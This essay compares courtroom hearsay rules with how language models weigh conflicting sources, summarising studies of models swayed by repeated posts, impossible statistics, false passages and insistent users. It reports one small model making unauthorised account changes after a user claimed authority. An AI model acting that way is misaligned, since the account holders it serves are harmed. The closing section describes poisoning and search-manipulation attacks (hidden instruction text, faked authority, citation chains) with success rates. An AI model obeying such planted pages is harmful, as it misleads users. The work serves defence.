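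This distinction carries over well to pages that people write to influence AI answers. A ferry company publishes a timetable so that passengers can catch the boat, and would publish it even if chatbots did not exist. An article titled "Which clinic in Turkey is best for dental implants?" on the site of the clinic it ranks first has hardly any use except to be found. A system can assess whether anyone would have needed the page, in this form, if no search engine or chatbot read it. Headings that copy the wording of likely queries, a site that no human-run page links to, and a publication date just after a dispute began are signs that nobody would have needed it.

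Using the test as a strict exclusion would throw out too much, because honest organisations also write for search engines. A drug regulator might publish a question-and-answer page because chatbots keep getting a dose wrong. An appeals court faced the same difficulty in *Lewis v. Baker* (1975). It admitted a railroad's accident reports because the employees who prepared them had not been involved in the accident and had no liability to avoid, whereas the engineer in *Palmer* had been driving the train. The author's stake in the answer therefore matters more than whether the author expected someone to use the page as evidence.

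In the likelihood-ratio model, *a* is the chance that an unreliable source would make a claim. If a page was written to influence answers, *a* should be close to 1 for any claim its author wants people to believe. The page can still be good evidence against its author. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it, so the injured plaintiff could have used anything in the engineer's statement that damaged the railroad. Similarly, a clinic's damaging admissions can be good evidence against it once the system has confirmed that the clinic wrote them.

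An adversary who knows about the test will try to make a page look like a working record. Inventing a timetable is easy, but a ferry company stands out if it has no passengers, no port listing and no complaints about late boats. An online-only business leaves fewer of these outside traces, so the test is weaker there.

### Chains of speakers and attacks on credibility

Web pages often report what someone else reported. Rule 805 admits hearsay within hearsay only if each statement in the chain qualifies for admission separately. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a 1930 New York case, the court excluded a police officer's report of a traffic accident because it relied on statements from bystanders, who did not share the officer's duty to report accurately.

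The rule prevents a doubtful source's claim from gaining credibility just because a reputable source repeats it. If a university's news page quotes a company's founder on how well the company's software works, the page is good evidence that the founder said so, but the claim about the software still depends on the founder's reliability. Longer chains are also less reliable. If three people in a chain each have a 90% chance of passing a claim on accurately, the chance that all of them did is about 73%. To apply the rule, a system has to record who is speaking at each step, which is feasible when pages name or link to their sources. When a page says only that "studies show" something, the system should assume that the unnamed source is no more reliable than average.

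Once a court has admitted hearsay, Rule 806 lets the opponent attack the absent speaker's credibility almost as though the speaker had testified. The opponent can raise bias, certain past convictions, or contradictory statements, and need not give the speaker a chance to explain the contradiction. This is the closest the rules come to cross-examining an absent speaker, and a model with a search tool can test a web page in a similar way by looking for other statements by the same author on the same point, an earlier version of the page, or a financial interest in the subject.

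A newly invented author has no record that could discredit them, so finding nothing against them is no reason to trust them. A competitor can also publish a statement under an honest author's name that contradicts the author's real ones, so the system needs to authenticate evidence against a source as carefully as it authenticates the source.

The table sets out the exceptions as a builder might use them.

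| Exception | Danger it is meant to reduce | Feature a system could compute | Cost to an adversary of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sense impression | Faulty memory; supposedly insincerity | Gap between the event and a timestamp that the host controls | Almost none, since software can post within seconds |
| Excited utterance | Insincerity | Emotional wording soon after a startling event | Almost none |
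| Business records | Faulty memory, careless perception | Regular entries over a long period; signs that customers or staff use them | Low for a few entries, high for years of entries with real users |
| Public records | Faulty memory, insincerity | An authenticated government domain and a legal duty to record this fact | High, unless the government itself is the adversary |
| Market reports and directories | Careless perception, insincerity | Use by named professionals; income from users instead of listed companies | Moderate, because hired reviewers can imitate users |
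| Learned treatises | Careless perception, insincerity | Specialist publisher, citations by unconnected specialists, no retraction | Moderate, since some journals print nearly anything for a fee |
| Statements against interest | Insincerity | A confirmed author and a claim that would cost that author money | Low for trivial admissions, high for expensive ones |
| Residual exception | Any of the four | Corroboration and a search for better evidence | Depends on the corroboration |

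None of the entries does much to reduce ambiguity, which courts leave mostly to the lawyers' arguments. A system can best reduce it by reading the surrounding text.

### Whether the reasons are true

The exceptions depend on claims about human behaviour that judges mostly made before anyone had tested them. In *United States v. Darnell Boyce* (2014), the appeals judge Richard Posner criticised two of the best-known exceptions. A woman named Portis had called the emergency services and said that Boyce had a gun, but she took it back after he sent her letters from prison telling her what to say. The trial judge had admitted the recorded call both as a present sense impression and as an excited utterance, which is a statement about a startling event made while the speaker is still under stress from it. Posner agreed with the outcome but thought that neither exception had any basis in psychology.

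His main objection to the first exception is that people can lie almost instantly. He quotes a law review article which concluded that a person needs less than one second to make up a lie, and notes that courts have treated statements as immediate when they were made 10, 16 and 23 minutes after the event. He also cites a 2012 study by Monica Whitty and colleagues, which found that spontaneous lies were more common than planned ones.

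That last finding supports him less than it seems to. Suppose that of every 100 statements, 95 are spontaneous and 5 are planned, and that 8 of the spontaneous statements and 2 of the planned ones are lies. Most lies are then spontaneous, as Whitty and colleagues found, but only about 8% of the spontaneous statements are lies, compared with 40% of the planned ones. To test the exception, a researcher would have to compare how often each kind of statement is false, rather than only count lies.

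The evidence on timing is more damaging. A 2017 meta-analysis by Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues confirmed that people in laboratory tasks take longer to lie than to tell the truth, but only by fractions of a second. A delay that short does not justify a rule that allows several minutes.

Posner argues against the excited utterance exception on the ground that stress may stop people scheming but also distorts what they notice. He quotes Robert Hutchins and Donald Slesinger, who made the same point in 1928. Kenneth Deffenbacher and colleagues found in a 2004 meta-analysis that high stress made eyewitnesses worse at identifying people and recalling details. The exception may therefore favor statements that are more sincere but rest on worse perception. It is a poor model for a retrieval system, because a liar can fake excitement in text, for example by typing in capitals.

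Portis's call probably did deserve more belief than her retraction because she made it before Boyce could influence her, a reason neither exception mentions. The useful interval is the time between the statement and the arrival of pressure or reward, which can be years. A forum post praising a sunscreen in 2015 is better evidence than one written later, in the week its manufacturer hired a marketing agency. To measure this interval, a system needs the statement's date from a source other than its author, such as a web archive.

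Afzali answered Posner in *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie* and concluded that the two exceptions need no change. Posner wanted to admit more hearsay. He proposed letting the residual exception replace much of the rest of the hearsay rules, so that hearsay would come in when it is reliable, when the jury can understand its strengths and limits, and when it will materially improve the chance of a correct verdict. Dunn (2019) explains in *The Residual Exception's Renaissance* that admission would then depend on how reliable the trial judge found each statement.

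### Excluding evidence or weighing it

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, had gone further in the 1820s. He thought courts should hardly ever exclude evidence for fear that it would mislead. He considered hearsay inferior evidence, but he thought a court that could no longer question the original speaker was better off hearing it with a warning than deciding without it.

Many legal systems are closer to Bentham than to the American rules. German judges, for example, decide for themselves how much weight to give evidence. Their code of criminal procedure requires them to hear a witness in person rather than read out a record of the witness's earlier statement, but it lets someone else testify to what the witness said. Appeal courts expect judges to treat such second-hand testimony cautiously and to look for supporting evidence. Judges must also explain their findings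 in writing.

England abolished the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases with the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and gave judges a list of things to consider when weighing it:

- whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker
- whether the speaker made the statement at about the time of the events
- whether it is hearsay at more than one remove
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent
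- whether it is an edited account, or one made with someone else's help or for a particular purpose
- whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of its weight

A builder could adopt this list almost unchanged as questions for a model to answer about a passage. The list covers the concern in *Palmer*, under "a particular purpose", and the concern about chains of speakers. The last item is useful for the web, where it would apply to a page that hides its owner or conceals text from human readers.

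The American drafters considered having judges weigh each hearsay statement individually, but rejected the idea. According to their notes in the U.S. Code, it would have given judges too much discretion and made rulings harder to predict and trials harder to prepare. Most of these reasons do not apply to a model. Nobody has to prepare for trial against it, and predictability has a drawback, because an adversary who can predict which pages a system admits can write a page that qualifies. Builders still need to predict the system's behaviour well enough to find its mistakes.

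The traditional reason for excluding hearsay is that jurors would give it too much weight. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Miene and colleagues, mock jurors gave hearsay considerably less weight than an eyewitness's account, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated. There is no similar reassurance about models in general. In the experiments described earlier, irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence and conflicting evidence made their responses inconsistent.

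People also find it hard to disregard what they have heard. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 2005 that judges who ruled information inadmissible were often influenced by it anyway. A jury avoids this problem when the judge keeps the information from it. Developers can do the same by having one program screen passages and pass only the accepted ones to the model that answers. A single model that does both jobs may be influenced by passages it has rejected, as the judges were.

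The best argument for excluding some pages is that an adversary can publish as many as a system will read, whereas a party can call only so many witnesses before a judge objects. Suppose a kind of page is worthless as evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, but a system gives each page 1.2 and treats the pages as independent. One page raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 1.2%, which does no harm. Thirty pages have a combined ratio of about 237 and raise it from 1% to 71%. A human judge who slightly overrates anonymous letters does less harm, because thirty rarely appear in one case.

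Weighing testimony therefore seems the better general policy for a retrieval system, with exclusion for types of page that an adversary can easily produce in bulk. A less drastic alternative is to limit the combined influence of each such type on the answer. This can be preferable because a page like the anonymous post about a closed bridge may be the only report there is. The post deserves some weight, but fifty more like it should not make the closure certain.

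### Machines as speakers

Under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement, so text or data that a machine generates by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the question was which side of the Mexican border agents had arrested a man on. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth satellite image with a marker labelled with GPS coordinates. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically once someone typed in the coordinates, so no person had asserted that it was in the right spot. The court said that if someone had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been that person's assertion and possibly hearsay.

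This makes machine output easier to admit than a person's statement, even though machines aren't necessarily accurate. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), law professor Andrea Roth argued that courts should treat some machines as sources whose credibility needs testing. Machines don't forget or deliberately lie, but their programming can lead them to produce falsehoods, their output can be ambiguous, and they can analyse events incorrectly. She recommended safeguards against these problems, such as letting the opposing party access the machine and point out inconsistencies in its output.

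A language model that writes web pages has all the weaknesses on Roth's list, and its owner can also instruct it to lie. A publisher that puts its name on the text still vouches for it, as people do for machine-written text in court. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. Unlike whoever published an unsigned web page, he could be made to answer for the text on the witness stand.

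The federal rules committee has tried to fill the gap with draft Rule 707. Rule 702 requires a human expert's opinion to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A party could avoid these requirements by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. In the committee's example, as reported by the law firm Proskauer, a party in a malpractice case offers an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's conditions to such "machine-generated evidence", with an exemption for simple instruments such as thermometers.

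The committee had approved publication by 8 votes to 1. The Justice Department dissented because it thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Public comment was mixed, according to Furman. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared that the wording would cover surveillance footage and location data that courts admit every day. Others objected that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. Roth suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Critics said the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, but she replied that "the status quo already allows this".

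The redraft of May 2026, which Furman sets out, refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires notice to the other side. It also presumes that the party offering the evidence will need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof such as convincing validation tests could be enough. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represented the people concerned, whether anyone tested the system in similar conditions, and whether evaluators independent of the developer examined it. Even if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the party offering them could succeed by showing a low error rate.

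Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for a new round of comment and to hear first from technical experts at its October meeting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years from that point.

A builder can apply the redraft's standard without waiting for the committee. A weather service meets it for a forecast of tomorrow's rain if it publishes how often its forecasts have been right. An unsigned article on drug interactions that a language model may have written does not meet it, because the system cannot identify the model or its error rate on the subject. The article may still lead the system to a drug label or journal paper that it can rely on instead.

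*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the lawyers' group LCJ, asks whether admitted AI evidence can be properly tested at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Unlike the engineer in *Palmer*, software may still be available to question. If a page quotes a chatbot's answer, a retrieval system can put the same question to that chatbot in several wordings. Contradictory replies would be a good reason to discount the quoted answer, much like the inconsistent statements that Rule 806 allows. Consistent replies would mean less, since a program can make the same mistake every time, and the company that runs it may have changed the model since the page appeared.

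## How models weigh sources that conflict

Philosophers and courts have worked out how a hearer should treat conflicting reports. To learn how language models treat them, researchers put contradictions in a model's input and record which claim its answer matches. They have tested conflicts between retrieved passages, between a passage and what the model learned in training, and between a user's claim and the model's earlier answer.

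### Which kinds of source models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. The tables in each pair described the same fictional person, building or event but differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The subjects were invented, so no model could have learned the right answer in training, and both versions were about equally plausible.

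The researchers then attributed the tables to fictional sources. A table might come from a government agency such as a town's civil registry, a newspaper such as the town's Herald, a private person with an ordinary name, or a social media user called something like @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between answers A and B, and its preference for A's source was

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them.

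If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A is attributed to the registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the effect of any preference for A's content. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of its position.

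All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

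This ranking fits the reasons courts give for admitting public records. But the models relied only on a name at the top of a table, which an impostor can type as easily as the registry's staff can. The preference is therefore reasonable only if another part of the system has already authenticated the source. It also should not apply to every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

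Builders can't reliably learn how a model ranks sources by asking it. When asked which of two sources was more credible, models usually confirmed the preference they had shown when choosing between tables, but they reversed it in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### When a weak source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues next set one table from a government agency against a contrary claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

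| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in source preference | Which side models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |

Two users supply the same evidence whether they share a table or have one each, but the effect was more than five times as large when the text appeared twice. A user who posts the same table twice adds no evidence, so the models clearly break Goldman's condition for counting a repeated opinion. They may also have given too little weight to the second user in the shared table, if that user had found the information independently.

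When the researchers told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, the effect weakened, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They trained one copy to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice as the other, unchanged copy gave without the repetition, while staying close to the original on ordinary prompts. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut repetition bias by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. Both figures come from conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, where the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 and the preference for the government source fell from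 29.6 to 21.5. The training examples included only newspapers and private persons, so the improvement extended to kinds of source the model hadn't seen in that training.

The test is still easy because the repeated tables were exact copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting. An adversary on the web would reword each copy and sign it with a different name, and nobody has shown that the fine-tuned model would recognise those copies as coming from one source.

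### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which a senior authority, an outside institution, an analyst and a reference source estimated the same quantity. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. Each model then had to give its own single estimate.

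In some chats the analyst described a sound method but reported statistics that the method could not have produced. The customer retention analyst had data on 2,400 customers and reported a rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, and the reported interval would require about eight million customers. The advertising analyst ran a campaign in 7 of 14 regions and reported a p-value (the probability of getting such a strong result by chance) of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions from 14, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical cases, although noise in such measurements limits it to about 0.75.

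When a model reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, it usually found the flaw. All six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews, and five identified the impossible correlation in at least 75%, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. But no model identified the p-value flaw in more than 23% of reviews. The models also criticised every valid claim, so criticism alone did not show that a model had found a flaw. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted only reviews that named the specific error.

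To measure the analyst's influence in the group chat, they used a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one chat, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the analyst's interval "seems unrealistically precise", then decided on an estimate of 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

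When the analyst was the only dissenter, a bare claim had little effect. Describing a sound method moved the models' estimates most of the way towards the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional movement, although anyone who noticed the error should have trusted the analyst less than if there had been no statistics. Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requiring an estimate. OLMo 3.1 always chose the analyst with the impossible statistics, and the other models did so 76% to 98% of the time, which suggests they were not just drawn to a precise number.

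The models did discount jargon from an unrelated field, which influenced them hardly more than a bare claim. So they checked whether the source seemed competent but mostly skipped the other check in the theory of vigilance, whether the content holds together. An adversary who knows this needs only to copy the style of a competent analyst and can use any figures.

Prompting models to check the figures did not reliably help. Asking them to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. Asking them to verify that the statistics were consistent, or giving them a checklist of the errors in the test, lowered some models' trust in both impossible and valid statistics, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. But the checklist lowered two models' trust more in impossible statistics than in valid ones, with GPT-5.4's index falling by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively and Claude Opus 4.5's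 by 0.39 and 0.18. It increased Qwen 32B's trust in both kinds. Builders also could not list every error in advance in such a checklist.

Pradhan and Goley also used probes to look for the missing check inside two open models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. In the group chats, a probe for whether the method was appropriate scored 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1, while one for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the claim by itself, probes could separate valid from impossible figures, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. The models seem not to have computed whether the statistics were possible when they had several sources to combine, although a simple probe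 could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Training can improve some judgements that prompting does not. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to write a verdict on each document and name the type of conflict before answering. The models' scores for refusing when the documents could not support an answer rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Mishra and colleagues labelled each document's quality by its web address, so this training would not teach a model to detect an impossible figure on a respectable site.

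### False passages against trained-in beliefs

A model often has its own answer before it reads a document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. The models answered first from training alone, then with a document that might contain an altered answer. When their first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

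Models were more likely to reject a document's answer when it was far from their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from its training, while the correct document gave 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg, and also 45 mg from an altered document, but kept its own answer when the altered figure was 3 mg or 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had assigned their own a low probability. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, because an extreme claim is less probable to begin with and a firm belief takes more evidence to overturn. They protect users better against misprints than against deliberate falsehoods, because a liar can choose a plausible figure such as 45 mg.

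Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on newer models with 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version, a single false sentence with no source came before the question. In the second, the model answered first and then read that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the facts, the model was told that the document might contain errors and to rely on its own knowledge.

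| Model | Followed the false sentence | After giving its own answer | After giving its own answer, well-known facts only | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 43% | 71% |

These figures overstate how often models gave up something they knew, because without the false sentence GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But not knowing the answers explains little of the result. In another version, which reminded the model of its earlier answer in the same message, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98% of the facts it had got right.

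If the models were treating the document as testimony, they trusted it far too much. When a model is 99% sure who directed a famous film, a report naming someone else needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to make the new name more likely than not. The fairly good source in the earlier calculations had a ratio of 41, and an anonymous sentence should have a much lower one. Judging by the last column, though, the models may have thought the user was asking what the document said. In that case they weren't deceived, just as a student who repeats a false sentence in a comprehension test isn't. But a user who asks a chatbot a question expects a true answer, and a system that treats web searches as comprehension tests will repeat whatever it finds, including false claims.

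A builder who wants to protect a model's firmest beliefs can't identify them just by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the model was given misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%. In further tests, beliefs held up better when the model also knew related facts, such as the rest of a mathematician's career as well as one post he had held. That fits the idea that hearers check what they are told against what they already believe, since a model with no related beliefs has nothing to check against.

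A passage's effect depends on what it claims as well as on its presence. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that when a passage conflicted with what a small Llama model had learned in training, the model gave the passage's answer 64% of the time. The figure was 65% when they paraphrased the passage, 32% when they shuffled its words, and 7% when they substituted an unrelated passage. When the passage supported both answers, the model mostly kept its own. They also point out that when a passage agrees with what the model learned, nobody can tell from the answer which one produced it. A system may therefore cite a page that made no difference to its answer.

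### True news from after training

A model that kept its trained-in beliefs would resist false passages, but it would also reject news. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told a Wired journalist, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web* reports that Wired attributed such errors to the date a model's training data ends. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not. ChatGPT's answer alone does not show whether it rejected reports it had found or failed to look for any.

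In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that seven models had wrongly judged false from training alone. They then gave the models correct articles about those claims. The share of claims that models still misjudged ranged from 2.7% for Llama3-8B to 75.5% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model.

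Llama3-8B did well on true news because it accepted nearly anything. On claims it had judged correctly every time without help, it kept that verdict only 30% of the time after reading a false article, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-v3. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite fault and still rejected 74% of the true claims, although it followed almost every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. The task probably explains much of the difference between Gemini's two results, because Sun and colleagues asked for a verdict on a claim, which encourages suspicion, while Jeripity Venkata asked an ordinary question.

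Having no memory of an event is strong evidence against it only if the model would have learned about it. Hume thought that an Indian prince who had never seen frost reasoned well when he refused to believe the first reports of it. Unlike the prince, a model reading about an event after its training can be told by its builders when its knowledge stops. Rejecting a report because the model has no memory of the event is most damaging for facts that change, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text persuades models least on these facts.

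Reminding a model of its cutoff date helps some models more than others. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell genuine academic references from fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 flagged as fabricated 75.9% of the genuine papers published after its training. With a reminder, it flagged none of those it judged, but it also declined to judge 52.7% of the older references. The reminder worked better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which declined to judge 48.9% of the newer references but only 8.7% of the older ones.

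A search that finds nothing can mislead a model in a similar way. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that rejected a video about an asteroid hitting the Moon because no news outlet had reported it. That was right, since an impact would have been news everywhere. But the system also took failed searches about local incidents as proof of fabrication. If a search would miss 60% of genuine incidents of that kind and find no reports of invented ones, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and should lower the probability that an incident is genuine from 50% to only about 38%.

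Newer evidence from a live search tool is more encouraging. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses 225 facts that had changed after February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of the open-ended questions about these facts correctly without searching and 93.5% with its own web search.

Luna's remaining errors often came from reading too little. In more than half of its searches, it answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening any of the pages. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. In one case, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, Luna confirmed that Chriss held the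 job and cited an old article on PayPal's own website. The article was authentic and had once been correct, but Luna should have looked for better evidence, as the residual exception to the hearsay rule requires.

Putting the right page directly into the prompt nearly eliminated the errors in two open models. On about 50 claims about sports, Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, improved only from 16 to 8. Walters and colleagues estimated which answer Qwen3-8b favoured at each of its layers, the successive stages of computation before each word. In the failures, the page put the new club ahead for some layers, but the old club, which the model had learned in training, overtook it in the last few.

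### Pressure from a user

Users also give testimony, and unlike web pages they can object to an answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested vigilance in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, by having a simulated user dispute answers that the model had given consistently. The user either corrected a wrong answer or proposed a wrong answer in place of a right one. The user might disagree, claim expertise, repeat the objection or cite a textbook, but never gave an argument.

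A model that yields less often may just be more stubborn, so Basta and colleagues borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions. With *H* as the share of right users to whom the model yields, and *F* as the share of wrong ones,

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative bias means that the model yields easily. Suppose one model yields to 80% of right users and 25% of wrong ones. Its discrimination is about 1.5 and its bias is close to zero. Another yields to 97% and 85%. It corrects more of its mistakes, but its discrimination is only about 0.8 and its bias is −1.5.

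The two GPT-6 models had discrimination scores of 1.5 to 1.8 and gave in to users who were wrong at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had discrimination scores below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave in in at least 96% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong.

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to yield to the user and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. A model that could not consult the book should have given the citation little weight. In this experiment the textbooks were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could even have used the citations to judge better. More forceful wording had little further effect on most models, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to yield.

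The models did much better when they had a fact to check. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that it had verified the user. Five of the seven never made an unauthorised change, including GPT-6 Luna, which had sometimes abandoned correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. Like the rule about taking phone numbers only from an organisation's own domain, this policy relies on a record that the person making the claim does not control.

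Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if the user's objection held up under a fresh check. With this instruction, Llama yielded to wrong users who claimed authority 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of correct objections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna yielded less often but was no better at telling correct objections from wrong ones. As with the instructions to check statistics, the prompt mostly changed how much the models doubted claims in general and did much less to help them single out false ones.

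### How far the results reach newer models

The repetition results come from older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Schuster and colleagues tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and measured the probability of a one-letter answer, so the models could not reason first. Reasoning might reduce the effect, but it was not enough to prevent errors in the models that Pradhan and Goley tested. Even when Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible retention figures in its reasoning, it endorsed the analyst 65% of the time.

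Greater size helps models weigh conflicting sources, but not reliably. Sun and colleagues scored models by subtracting the rate at which false evidence misled them from the rate at which true evidence corrected them. Llama 3 scored −0.66 with 8 billion parameters and +0.50 with 70 billion. But in Basta and colleagues' test, a later Llama model with 70 billion parameters yielded to users more than any other model, including one with 3 billion.

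The most recent models in these studies perform best, which suggests that models are getting better at telling good testimony from bad. But the studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna and the GPT-6 Luna models with outdated facts and insistent users, not with repeated passages or impossible statistics. None of the studies covers the largest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by December 2026. A builder can afford to test one of those models, since Jeripity Venkata's 9,970 test questions cost about $110.

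## How false sources are made to look credible

In most of those experiments, the researchers altered a fact or had a user insist on a wrong answer, and did little else to make the falsehood convincing. Someone who profits from a false answer can also manipulate other things that make a claim credible, such as who seems to be making it, how many others seem to agree, what it cites and which site publishes it.

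In an early test, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to databases of millions of texts, and systems using those databases then gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The attacker could add text to the database and knew the question in advance. On the open web anyone can publish, but a false page has to compete with real ones, and its author can only guess what people will ask.

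Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this harder case with a framework called SearchGEO. They gave 13 models 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and let the models search as often as they liked. Software between the model and the search engine returned up to ten real Google results. In the attacked runs, it replaced the top result or the top three with pages promoting an invented brand. Each model answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the brand, which no model did with clean results.

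Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the brand in its 264 attacked cases, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of its own. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable, at 31.4%. The rate also varied with the type of attack.

| What the attacker faked | Average success, 13 models | Highest success for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the model instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text stating false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
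| A search extract that did not match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Authority (one page) | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Agreement (three pages) | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority with a chain of citations (three pages) | 37.2% | 75.0% |

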